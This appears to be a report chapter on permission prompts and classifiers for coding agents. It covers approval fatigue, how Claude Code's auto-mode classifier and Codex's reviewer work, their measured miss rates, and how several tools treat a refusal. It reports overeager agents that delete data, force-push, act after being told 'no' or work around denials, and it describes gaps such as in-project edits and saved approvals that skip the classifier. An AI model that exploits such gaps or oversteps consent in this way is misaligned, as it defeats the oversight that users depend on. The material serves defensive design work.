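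Running the call without asking has an expected loss of p × L. With a prompt, an unacceptable action runs only if the person misses it, so the expected loss falls to p × (1 − d) × L, but the prompt itself costs c. Asking is cheaper when c + p × (1 − d) × L is less than p × L, which simplifies to a short rule:

> Ask when p × d × L is greater than c.

The left side is the average loss that a prompt prevents. In an invented example, 1% of calls of some kind are unacceptable, each of those costs $2,000, and each prompt costs $1. Without prompts, the expected loss is $20 per call. If the person catches 17% of the bad calls, a prompt saves $3.40 on average, well above its cost. If the person pays less attention and catches only 5%, a prompt saves $1 and only breaks even, even though the calls are just as dangerous.

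Designers of interactive software have considered for decades when a program should act and when it should ask. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) cites a 1999 paper by Eric Horvitz that recommended choosing between the two by comparing their expected benefits and drawbacks.

The rule leaves out wrongful refusals. A hurried person may refuse a harmless action, and the agent then has to find another way or give up. If people refuse acceptable actions with probability f, and losing one costs B, asking adds an expected cost of (1 − p) × f × B. The rule also treats each prompt separately, although each one leaves the person with less attention for the next. In the example, fifty needless prompts cost $50 in interruptions, and they may also cut the value of the fifty-first from $3.40 to $1. Finally, the rule relies on the average loss, which is a poor guide when a single loss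 could be ruinous. A company that could not survive losing its customer database should pay more than the expected loss to protect it.

A third choice is to block the call outright. This prevents the whole loss but also stops every acceptable action, giving up an expected benefit of (1 − p) × B. The table continues the invented case, with d at 17% and no wrongful refusals.

| Choice | Expected cost | If a needless block costs $5 | If a needless block costs $50 |
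|---|---|---|---|
| Run | p × L | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Ask | c + p × (1 − d) × L | $17.60 | $17.60 |
| Block | (1 − p) × B | $4.95 | $49.50 |

A needless block does little harm when the agent can easily reach its goal another way, so blocking is then better than showing a prompt that people mostly approve without checking. If the person paid full attention to each prompt, asking would cost only $1 and would be the best choice in both columns.

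The calculation applies only to actions that nobody has ruled on. If the programmer has refused forced pushes, the harness blocks them without calculating anything. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a framework for assistants that act on their own initiative, similarly excludes outside actions with unknown authorisation from the agent's options, though the agent may still ask for authorisation.

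### What people catch at a prompt

People who face many permission prompts pay less attention to each one, an effect known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment that compared how often people and auto mode's action classifier catch a dangerous command.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran either way.

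The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked it in 937, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers caught only 6 that the classifier allowed. Neither stopped the remaining 110.

Early in a session, the testers caught about 17% of the planted commands. After 50 or more earlier prompts, they caught about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The invented case uses the testers' two rates. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because even fresh testers missed about five in six commands.

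Figures from real use are harder to interpret. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most prompts concern harmless commands, so an attentive person would approve most of them too. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. This suggests they read plans more closely, although rejecting a plan is often a way to ask for changes. The "No" option for a plan keeps the agent planning and lets the person describe what should be different.

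Many users have turned prompts off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode. Without a classifier, these users' agents would often run with no review.

Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and some return to manual approval for their riskiest work, which could make harm more common in those sessions even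 if the people reviewing them were equally careful.

The experiment avoids that problem because the people and the classifier were tested on the same commands, but it has other limits. Anthropic tested its own product, and it benefits when its agents run longer without interruption. The testers were not working on their own code, so a wrong approval could not hurt them. Someone with a live database to lose might read more carefully. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in these sessions, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. It also doesn't say whether the position of the planted prompt was randomized. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, the fall from 17% to 5% partly reflects which people got that far.

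A survey without Anthropic's involvement found a similar lack of attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without looking closely more often than those who did not, so warning people about the danger may not be enough. The answers are self-reported, and the sample does not represent developers in general.

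Better prompts can raise d without adding questions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 reports, the user had let actions run without prompts. In 31, the prompt had shown a command without its effects. A person who reads `python3 setup.py` sees a routine command, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. If the prompt listed the files the command would delete, the person could judge whether to allow it.

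A harness also should not treat a long run of approvals as a request to stop asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. Software that learns to predict a user's answers needs the same caution. Where people approve 97% of prompts, a program that always guessed "yes" would be right 97% of the time but would miss every refusal.

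### How auto mode's classifier works

In auto mode, Claude Code sends most risky actions to a classifier instead of to the person. Anthropic documents the sequence, which applies to a forced push as follows:

1. The permission check applies the stored deny, ask and allow rules. If the project had no ask rule, Monday's approval of `git push` would let the forced push run at this step, and the classifier would never see it. Auto mode does suspend allow rules that could run almost any code, such as one for all `python` commands.
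2. The harness approves reads and most edits inside the project folder without consulting the classifier.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, network requests and changes outside the folder.
4. In the first stage, the classifier answers only whether to block, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking. Most actions pass here.
5. If the first stage flags the action, the classifier receives the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully. The second answer decides.
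6. If the answer is to block, the model can try something else, up to the limits on repeated blocks described earlier.

Someone who wants the classifier to check every push can turn on the `classifyAllShell` setting, which suspends all allow rules for shell commands while auto mode is active. An ask rule for forced pushes would still bring up a prompt.

When Claude Code itself sends the request, the classifier receives the person's messages, the project's file of standing instructions, and the agent's tool calls other than simple reads and searches. It does not receive the agent's prose, so the agent cannot persuade it that an action is safe. It also does not receive tool results, so instructions planted in files and web pages do not reach it that way.

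A classifier that doesn't see tool results cannot tell whether an agent looked up a job's identifier or made it up. In one incident Anthropic describes, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the closest name on a shared cluster. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse on actions that went beyond the user's request. With only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

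The classifier's block rules are written instructions, and Anthropic supplied more than twenty at launch. They cover actions that:

- destroy data or send it outside, such as a forced push or a mass deletion in cloud storage
- weaken security, for example by turning off logging or changing the agent's own permissions
- rely on something the agent has no reason to trust, such as a password it happened to find
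- bypass review or affect other people, such as deploying to production or changing shared systems

The person can lift most of these blocks by naming the action precisely. "Clean up the repo" does not authorise a forced push, and even "You can force-push" is not enough, because it does not name the branch. Anthropic's rules apply in a fixed order. `hard_deny` rules come first, and neither exceptions nor the person's stated wishes override them. Ordinary block rules, called `soft_deny`, come next, and either an exception or an explicit request can lift them.

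The built-in `hard_deny` rule covers sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To do so anyway, the person has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add their own `hard_deny` rules, but these are also prose that a model interprets, so the classifier could still allow an action it was told never to allow. A refusal that has to hold therefore still belongs in a deny rule.

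Helper agents get extra checks because their instructions come from the main agent instead of the user, which would make any task look authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the helper starts, when it can still compare the task with the person's request. It then reviews the helper's actions as they occur and the helper's whole record at the end. A problem found at the end leads only to a warning, because the actions have already run.

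### What the classifier misses

The 0.4% rate of mistaken blocks on 10,000 ordinary staff calls, mentioned earlier, comes from an evaluation that Anthropic published in March 2026. The evaluation also included 52 real actions by agents that overstepped their instructions, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With only 52 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The first stage alone missed 6.6%, but it blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls. Anthropic added the second stage to reduce those mistaken blocks and accepted more misses.

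In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but interpreted the person's consent too broadly. In one case, a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier took this as permission for a force push. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

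Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode in April on requests that left the target or the acceptable risk unclear. The agent made 253 changes in response to 128 such requests. Auto mode let through 81% of the changes that went beyond what the user had authorised. One reason was that 93 of the 253 changes were edits inside the project, which the classifier does not check. The agent often edited files instead when the command-line tool it expected was missing. The classifier did check the other 160 changes, but it allowed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

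Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since then. Its input now includes, for example, whether a project has unsaved changes when a command might discard them. Apollo Research, an AI safety company that Anthropic engaged, inserted artificial attacks into records of real sessions. After Anthropic acted on the first results, the share of attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the improvement was on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

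| Test | What the classifier judged | Bad actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Real overeager actions and ordinary staff calls | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | 160 actions after ambiguous requests | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 1,053 planted dangerous commands | 11% | Not reported |
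| Anthropic, August 2026 | Artificial attacks after improvements | 7% | Not reported |

The rates differ so much mainly because the tests differ. A clearly dangerous command is easier to recognise than an ordinary deletion that exceeds a vague request. Ji and colleagues say their result does not contradict Anthropic's. The August announcement gives no new figure for the 52 real cases. In the invented case, a reviewer that misses 11% of bad calls leaves an expected loss of $2.20 per call, and one that misses 70% leaves about $14. A builder using a published rate therefore has to check whether their users' requests are as clear as those in the test.

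Anthropic also commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test planted instructions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only about 0.09% succeeded against Claude models running without it. Because the models resisted almost every attack on their own, the test provides little evidence about the classifier.

### Other reasons to ask

In OpenAI's Codex, most commands run inside a sandbox without review, and the agent has to request permission to go beyond it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode in which a separate agent answers those requests. The paper illustrates this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. Under manual approval, each of the 720 would have interrupted someone. The reviewer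 denied 7 of them. The agent found a safer alternative for 4 of those and stopped to ask the user about the other 3.

This trigger is precise and takes little work to apply, because the operating system enforces the boundary and nobody has to estimate a risk. But a sandbox usually lets the agent write to its project folder, so the agent could delete the only copies of some interviews there without approval. OpenAI notes in its documentation that the reviewer evaluates only requests to cross a boundary. The reviewer also makes mistakes. In one of OpenAI's tests, it denied 90.3% of the artificial overeager actions and let the rest through.

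**Estimated risk.** A harness can limit its questions to actions that look risky. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests considering whether anyone can reverse the action, whether it affects other people, how much it costs, how new it is in this setting and how confident the agent is. In the cost rule, the first three help estimate L and the last two help estimate p. None helps with d, so a builder could follow the whole list and still produce more prompts than people will read.

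Wang, Li and Tian cite an experimental system that asks only about risky actions. In controlled tests, it stopped every targeted attack and reduced the agent's usefulness by 2%. No product they examined had adopted it by April 2026.

The text of a command is often a poor guide to risk. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes temporary build files and recreates them. But a file in the project defines what "clean" means, so the same command could delete the source code in another project. The paper's system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy with no network access. It records which files the command changes, which secrets it reads and which connections it attempts, and a model compares these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the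 earlier state and gives the agent a reason.

Caper was tested on 682 tasks that could lead to harm and on 102 in which an ordinary-looking tool hid the harm. The table shows the share of tasks that ended in harm.

| Reviewer | 682 varied tasks | 102 tasks with concealed harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| Caper in the experimenters' own harness | 6.7% | 7.8% |

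The middle two rows give the fairest comparison, because both reviewers ran in the same harness. The results do not measure auto mode exactly as Anthropic supplies it, because the classifier used an OpenAI model and the agent used another company's model. In its own harness, Caper blocked only 1% of harmless copies of the concealed tasks. When the same model decided without the record of effects, harm on the concealed tasks still fell to 17.6%, but the model blocked 61.8% of the harmless copies.

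A harness could show a person the same list of effects, which would address the uninformative prompts in the file-damage reports. But a trial run works only for effects that the harness can undo. It can't undo a sent email, for example, so the trial has to run without a connection to the outside. The harness also has to apply its deny rules before the trial, because a person who refused an action did not agree to a trial run of it.

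The agent can present its whole **plan** before it starts, so the person can object once instead of answering dozens of prompts. People seem to read plans more closely than commands, and changing direction is easy before any work has been done. Wang, Li and Tian recommend settling ambiguities at this stage, because the person is already thinking about the task.

Approving a plan does not enforce it, however. In Claude Code, approval switches the session to another mode, such as auto mode, but the harness does not compare later commands with the plan. Suppose the programmer approves a plan that says "keep the old exports until Monday". The agent can read that sentence, but no rule stops it from deleting the exports. A harness that uses plans as a trigger for asking should let the person turn such sentences into deny rules when they approve the plan, and should ask again before the agent does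 anything irreversible that the plan did not mention.

**The agent's own uncertainty.** *A2H* (2026), a proposed standard for messages from agents to people, has an agent ask when its confidence in its next action falls below a threshold, when it is stuck, and before any irreversible action. A confidence threshold alone would not have helped in the March exchange, where the model decided that "no" meant "stop asking" and went ahead. Overeager agents are dangerous because they take wrong steps without doubting them. Claude Code's auto mode also encourages the model to keep working without clarifying questions, which removes some of the questions it would otherwise ask when uncertain.

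An agent's uncertainty is more useful for deciding when to ask what a person wants than for deciding what that person permits. Wang, Liu and Wang model several agents that each lack some information and share one busy person who can supply it. An agent can search for the answer, continue with other work or submit a question. Each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed, so at some point it is better to ask. If there is a 50% chance that the records contain the answer, and a search finds it half the time when it is there, the first search has a 25% chance of success. If that fails, the second has about a 17% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 10% chance.

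The best time to ask depends on more than the agent's uncertainty. An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, because the person can answer while it keeps working. When several questions are waiting, the best order to ask them in depends on all of them. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that took this into account cost 18% to 31% less on average than three standard rules for when to ask.

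The model assumes that the person always answers correctly, so it doesn't account for approval fatigue. It also covers only missing information, not missing permission. An agent can look up which time zone the company uses for its reports, but it cannot get permission to delete a folder by searching old messages, because any approval it finds there was for an earlier action.

### When nobody is there to answer

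If nobody is there to answer, a prompt holds up the work without catching any mistakes, so the harness should either run the action or block it. In the hypothetical example, running the action has an expected loss of $20, so blocking it is cheaper unless having it done tonight is worth more than about $20.

Joshi likewise recommends that an unattended turn immediately refuse anything that would normally trigger a prompt. No one is there to answer, so waiting with a time limit would only add delay.

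The harness also has to determine whether anyone is there to answer. Joshi would have it decide this separately for each turn, based on the message that started the turn. Suppose the programmer gives the agent a task at five o'clock and goes home, and the agent reaches a usage limit. When the limit resets at two in the morning, the harness automatically sends a message to continue. A program started this turn, even though a person started the conversation. If the harness marked the whole conversation as attended, it might show a prompt that nobody is there to answer, or let the agent act with permissions meant for a supervised session.

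Under Joshi's approach, people have to write allow rules in advance for the actions that unattended work needs. Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode supports this by denying calls that would otherwise bring up a prompt. Auto mode is less restrictive and leaves unlisted actions to the classifier. The classifier's misses matter more overnight, because no one will see those actions until later. Deny rules, a sandbox and credentials limited to the task should cover anything that would be hard to undo.

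A good overnight task has a clear measure of success and produces something a person can review before it takes effect. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes such a task at Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology. One agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and had three proposed code changes ready for review in the morning. Nuro's engineers also use their settings to block the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletions.

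Reviewing forty blocked actions in the morning would bring back approval fatigue, so the harness should drop any that the agent no longer needs and list those with lasting effects first.

### Whether a model can replace the person

Wang, Li and Tian argue that agents will still need human decisions even if models improve. Two of their reasons, covered earlier, are that some of the necessary information is known only to the person and that an attacker may be able to manipulate the judging model too. They also argue that a direct statement is more reliable than an inference. If a person allows reading only inside `/project`, software can check every file access against that rule. A model deciding whether reading a system file is "relevant" to fixing a web application has to guess what the person would accept.

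Their evidence from industry quickly became dated. In April 2026, they reported that none of 21 products let a model alone decide whether an action was safe, and took this as a sign that companies had learned to rely on people. Anthropic had introduced auto mode in March and made it a default in August. By the end of April, the review agent was handling most use of the Codex desktop application within OpenAI. Both products still let people write rules and return some decisions to the user, but a model now makes most routine decisions.

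People cannot answer every permission prompt, which limits how far a system can rely on them. Wang, Li and Tian accept this and compare the prompts with browser warnings about unsafe websites, which most people once ignored. People followed those warnings more often after researchers simplified the wording, reduced the number of warnings and made the safe choice automatic. Permission prompts could improve in the same way. But Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of clearly dangerous commands even early in a session, so fewer prompts alone would not be enough.

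Anthropic's evidence doesn't show that the classifier can replace all human review, because Anthropic compared it with people clicking through routine prompts, not with an engineer carefully checking a change to a system they know. In March, Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode would arguably be a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. It still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

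Some users of auto mode set similar limits. In Vorwerck's interviews, an engineer at the software company Gusto goes back to checking each tool call when working on production infrastructure. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic selected and published these interviews, so they describe satisfied customers and don't show how common the practice is. In more than half of the answers about what would justify more autonomy in the independent survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, respondents asked for agents with firm limits, visible actions or reversible effects, none of which a more accurate reviewer provides by itself.

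A harness needs a model to spot dangerous actions, because a model's attention does not decline after fifty prompts, and it needs the person to confirm what they meant. In most of its errors in March, the classifier recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly decided that a vague remark had authorised it. When a model finds an action dangerous and the person has not clearly approved it, the harness should therefore ask the person, or block the action if nobody is there.

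This produces few prompts, and each is more likely to matter. Suppose a reviewer filters out nearly all harmless calls, so that half the calls that reach the person are unacceptable, rather than 1%. If the other figures from the invented case stay the same and the catch rate is only 17%, each $1 prompt prevents an expected loss of $170.

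## Comparing how current tools handle a refusal

If the programmer had been using a different agent on Thursday, the same "No" might have ended the agent's work or stopped only the push. Under some default settings, the agent would have pushed without asking. Makers change this behaviour every few weeks, so buyers should check each dated statement here against the version they plan to install.

The answers for Claude Code come from documentation that Anthropic had online in late November 2026. Most of the answers for Codex come from OpenAI's documentation of May and June 2026, chiefly *Agent approvals & security*. OpenOxide's *Approval Flow*, an undated reading of several agents' source code, describes the prompts in Codex and OpenCode. The evidence for Google's Gemini CLI, GitHub's Copilot CLI and the code editor Cursor is the survey by Wang, Li and Tian, which describes these products as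 of April 2026. It classifies their controls but rarely covers what happens after a person refuses. "Not established" in the table means that these sources do not settle whether the product has the feature.

| Question | Claude Code | Codex | OpenCode | Gemini CLI | Copilot CLI | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the evidence | November 2026 | May to August 2026; prompt options undated | Undated; default from March 2026 | April 2026 | April 2026 | April 2026 |
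| What does "No" stop? | The turn, or only the call if the person adds a comment | The turn, in the terminal; other interfaces can decline one call | The call and all other waiting requests; whether the turn ends is not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Is "No" remembered? | No, with one exception | No | No | Not established | Not established | Not established |
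| Can the person add a reason? | Yes, on most prompts | Yes, apparently as the next message | In the terminal, only for a helper agent's request | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Does a "no" typed in chat bind anything? | Only in auto mode, and only for actions the classifier reviews | No rule; the optional reviewer can read it | No | Not established | Not established | Not established |
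| Where do deny rules live? | Settings files | `.rules` files for commands; configuration for network addresses | Configuration | A TOML policy file | A `--deny-tool` option at launch | An administrator's policy |
| What happens with nobody present? | Denial in Manual and `dontAsk` modes; the classifier decides in auto mode | With prompts off, the sandbox mode decides | The prompt waits without a time limit | Not established | Not established | Not established |
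| What is the default? | Auto mode in interactive sessions | Free work inside a sandbox, prompts to leave it | Most actions allowed | Asks before actions | No access to a folder until the person trusts it | Edits run, shell commands prompt |

### What "No" stops

In Claude Code's main conversation, the harness ends the turn after a "No" unless the person adds a comment. The comment field is easy to miss because the person has to move to "No" and press Tab to open it. Prompts for fetching a web page or using the browser have no comment field.

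Until version 2.1.235, pressing Shift+Tab while typing a comment in this field on a file-change prompt selected the option that allows the action for the rest of the session. Anthropic writes that Claude Code then approved the action and discarded the comment. Someone explaining a refusal could therefore accidentally approve the action for the session.

Codex separates declining a command from aborting the turn, but only in its programming interface. A change to its source code, *feat: include available decisions in command approval requests*, defines two negative answers. The agent continues the turn after `decline`, but the harness immediately interrupts the turn after `cancel`. OpenAI's *Codex App Server* defines a turn as one user request and all the agent work that follows, so `cancel` ends work on the whole request.

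For commands and file changes, the terminal prompt offers only the abort. OpenOxide lists a single negative answer, "No, and tell Codex what to do differently", which suggests that the person then types the correction as a new message. When an outside tool server asks the person for information, the same program offers both "No, but continue without it" and "Cancel this request". An editor or web application built on Codex could offer both choices for commands too, so a company whose developers use several of these interfaces should test what "No" does in each.

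Choosing "Reject" in OpenCode also rejects every other request waiting in the same session. According to OpenOxide, this keeps the agent from stalling on the next prompt after a refusal. It may surprise someone who refuses the first of four requests and expects to judge the others separately.

OpenCode raises different errors for a rejection without a message and a rejection with one. The code that runs the agent loop could use this difference to stop after the first and continue after the second, as Claude Code does, but it is not established whether it does. In the terminal, OpenCode asks for a reason only when the request comes from a helper agent, so a person who refuses the main agent has to explain in a separate message.

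### What the product remembers

Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode can all save an approval given at the permission prompt, but an ordinary "No" leaves no rule in any of them. In Claude Code, "Yes, and don't ask again" for a shell command normally writes a rule to disk that covers the whole repository in later sessions, while an approval of file edits ends with the session. Codex can save an approval that covers every command with the same beginning. OpenCode's "Allow always" lasts until the program restarts, and it also approves any waiting request that the new rule covers.

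Claude Code has one exception. The first time the agent uses a file tool in auto mode to read something outside its working folders, the prompt offers two kinds of approval and two kinds of refusal. One of the refusals, "No, and block reads outside the working directories from now on", saves a setting that makes the file tools refuse such reads in every session and permission mode. To lift the block, the person has to remove the setting from each settings file that contains it and restart any running session.

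The protection is weaker for shell commands. Anthropic says commands it recognises as reading files outside those folders bring up a prompt instead of failing. Even so, the design shows that a "never" button is practical when the harness can define the refused action exactly. A read outside a folder is much easier to define than a forced push, which an agent can write in many ways.

Aider, another open-source coding assistant, saves refusals more generally. According to OpenOxide, its prompts for shell commands and several other actions include a "Don't ask again" answer that means no. If the person chooses it, Aider automatically answers no to the same question about the same command for the rest of the session, without showing the prompt. The record covers only identical text and disappears when Aider closes.

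Claude Code and Codex both keep a list of actions that the reviewing model has blocked. In Claude Code, the person can open the list under `/permissions` and approve an action so that the agent may retry it. In Codex, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* as of May 2026, the harness records up to ten recent denials in each conversation, and the person can use `/approve` to choose one for a single retry. The approval covers only that exact action, and the reviewer checks the retry and can deny it again. Neither company documents a similar list of calls that the person refused.

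### What a typed refusal does

OpenCode's permission check is not affected by anything typed in the conversation, as the March exchange showed. In Claude Code's Manual mode, a typed "no" is also just text for the model. Anthropic notes that asking Claude in chat to change the permission mode has no effect.

Auto mode is the exception, because its classifier blocks actions that match a limit typed in chat, such as "don't push", until the person lifts that limit. An approval typed in chat covers only the one action the person named, unless they say it also applies in future.

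But the classifier can enforce a boundary only on actions it reviews, and several kinds of action run without reaching it. The order of checks that Anthropic published in November leaves two gaps in addition to the loss through compaction described earlier:

- **Edits inside the project.** The harness approves most of these before the classifier sees them. If someone types "leave the billing code alone", the model may obey, but no check stops an edit to the billing files.
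- **Actions with a saved approval.** An allow rule takes effect before the classifier's review. If the programmer approved all pushes on Monday and types "don't push" on Thursday, the saved rule lets an ordinary push run.

The second gap affects many people. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written an allow rule for shell commands as of June 2026. For 43% of users, those rules covered a language interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. Auto mode suspends rules that broad, but a narrow rule for `git push` stays active. A deny rule closes both gaps for the actions it matches, because the harness applies it first.

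Codex's optional reviewer similarly never sees edits inside the sandbox, so it cannot enforce an instruction like "leave the billing code alone". When it does judge a request, it reads the person's messages, so a typed refusal can count against the action, but OpenAI does not promise that it will.

Plan mode in Claude Code is a firmer way to refuse all changes for a while, because the harness normally blocks edits until the person approves a plan. Starting an interactive terminal session with bypass mode available removes that protection. According to Anthropic, the model is still instructed to plan without editing, but any edit it attempts runs without asking the person for approval. The status bar still shows plan mode, although the refusal now depends on the model following that instruction.

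### Where deny rules live

Claude Code reads deny rules from its settings files. A team can put project rules under version control, individuals can add their own, and an organisation can impose settings that developers cannot override. The `/permissions` dialog shows every rule and the file it comes from. Since version 2.1.234, a rule added there while the agent is working applies to its next tool call. Earlier versions held the change until the turn had finished, so a rule added after one dangerous command could not block another in the same turn.

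In Codex, command rules sit in `.rules` files, for example in the user's `~/.codex/rules/` folder. OpenAI's *Rules* calls the feature experimental and says it controls which commands can run outside the sandbox. Such a rule does not necessarily protect files inside the project. The sandbox itself makes the project's `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` folders read-only, so under default settings an agent cannot change the Codex configuration stored there.

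In Codex, a `deny` entry for a network address always overrides an `allow` entry, but the harness enforces the list only if someone has turned on the `network_proxy` feature, which was off by default in June. If network access is on and that feature is off, commands can reach any address, including those the person has denied.

The survey places the controls of the other three products at different levels. Gemini CLI reads its policy from a file in TOML, a simple configuration format, and can distinguish between parameter values within one tool call. Copilot CLI takes `--deny-tool` options on the command line, so the refusal depends on how somebody starts the session. Cursor has rules files, which contain ordinary language that the model is supposed to follow, and an administrator policy, which the software enforces and which can allow an action, warn, require a further check, or deny it.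 People might call either of these "rules", so a buyer who hears that Cursor "supports rules" has to ask which one is meant.

### What happens when nobody answers

Claude Code can treat an unanswered question as a refusal. The `claude -p` command runs a task without an interactive session. Since version 2.1.302, these runs start in Manual mode unless someone chooses another mode, and the harness denies any call that would need approval. The stricter `dontAsk` mode also denies calls that match an ask rule. The project's rule about forced pushes would therefore prompt the programmer during the day and block the push overnight.

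In auto mode, Claude Code puts a two-minute timer on one kind of prompt, a request to delete a critical folder such as the home directory. If the timer runs out, the harness denies the command. Any key press stops the countdown. After three such prompts have timed out, the harness denies further deletions of this kind immediately until the person sends a new message. Anthropic introduced the timer in version 2.1.281. It is a simple way to detect that the person has left without relying on a model's judgment.

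Codex's `never` approval policy turns off prompts and leaves the sandbox to set the limits, so it works differently from `dontAsk`, though the two look similar. The agent can only read files in a read-only sandbox, but with full access it can do anything the user's account can do. A reviewer therefore has to check both the approval policy and the sandbox mode to know whether an action will be allowed or blocked when the agent doesn't ask. A finer-grained setting lets the person keep some categories of prompt and reject others automatically.

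Scripts written before August 2026 may need changes. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the release of 7 August removed the `--full-auto` option and added `--approve-for-me`, which sends approval requests to the reviewing model. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, from the end of August, adds that OpenAI retired the `untrusted` policy, which had required approval for every command outside a set of known-safe reads. Since version 0.150.0, the sandbox has also blocked file access when it cannot determine which permission applies. On Linux, such access could previously go through, so an agent that worked in July may report new errors on the same task.

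OpenCode suspends the tool call until the person replies, with no time limit. The action cannot run in the meantime, but an agent that asks for permission in the evening may do nothing more until morning. Aider's `--yes-always` option instead answers automatically. It approves new files but, despite its name, refuses every shell command, which is the more dangerous action.

**Repeated denials.** When Codex's reviewer denies an action, the harness passes the reviewer's reasons to the agent and tells it not to reach the same outcome by a workaround. The agent may continue only with a materially safer alternative. Otherwise, it must stop and ask. If the reviewer issues 3 denials in a row, or 10 within its last 50 reviews in the same turn, the harness aborts the turn. Claude Code's limits on repeated blocks, described earlier, do not end an unattended run. Codex's limit suits unattended runs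 better, because an agent with ten denials is probably misunderstanding its task or trying to get around a boundary.

### How the defaults treat a forced push

The defaults determine what happens for anyone who never opens the settings. Suppose the programmer installs each tool without writing any rules or saving any approvals, and the agent requests an ordinary push, then a forced one.

Claude Code starts interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode. This has been the default on the individual and Team plans since August 2026 and on every plan since version 2.1.283, except in organisations that use its configuration for US health data. The classifier normally allows an ordinary push to the project's own repository, even to the main branch, if the content passes its other checks. It should block the forced push. The programmer then sees a notification rather than a question, and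 the agent looks for another way.

In Codex, both pushes need approval because they use the network, which the default sandbox turns off. By default, Codex asks the programmer for that approval. This interrupts the programmer more often but also lets them judge the ordinary push. For a folder without version control, OpenAI recommends starting in read-only mode, where even an edit needs approval.

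OpenCode allowed most actions by default in March 2026, so both pushes would probably have run without asking. Its prompt and three answers help only if the person's settings bring them up. Cursor asked before shell commands in April, and Gemini CLI's restricted default asked before every action. Copilot CLI would first have asked the person to trust the folder, but the survey does not cover how it would have handled the pushes after that. Copilot CLI and Cursor also each have a non-default mode that skips approvals. The survey classes these modes as open, meaning that everything runs unless the person restricts it.

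### What the April 2026 survey counted

Wang, Li and Tian examined 59 academic papers, 21 production systems and 26 security plugins. They found that 16 of the 21 systems let people limit what an agent can reach, 15 ask for approval while the agent runs, and 14 accept written policies. Two other approaches appeared in papers but in none of the systems. One labels data by how far the agent should trust it, and the other, which the researchers call intent anchoring, checks each action against the user's original request.

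The survey's detailed table of policies has 14 entries for production systems, but they cover only 11 products, because three entries concern Claude Code and two concern Cursor. By the survey's own classification, 5 of the 14 are instructions that the model is only asked to follow, not rules that software enforces. A written policy on a product's feature list is therefore weak evidence that the agent will obey a refusal.

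The survey's claim that no deployed system relies on a model alone was already doubtful when it appeared. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced the classifier as a research preview for Team customers. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, dates the launch to 24 March and quotes documentation in which a separate model "decides whether the action matches what you asked for". This check is close to what the survey defines as intent anchoring, its category with no production systems.

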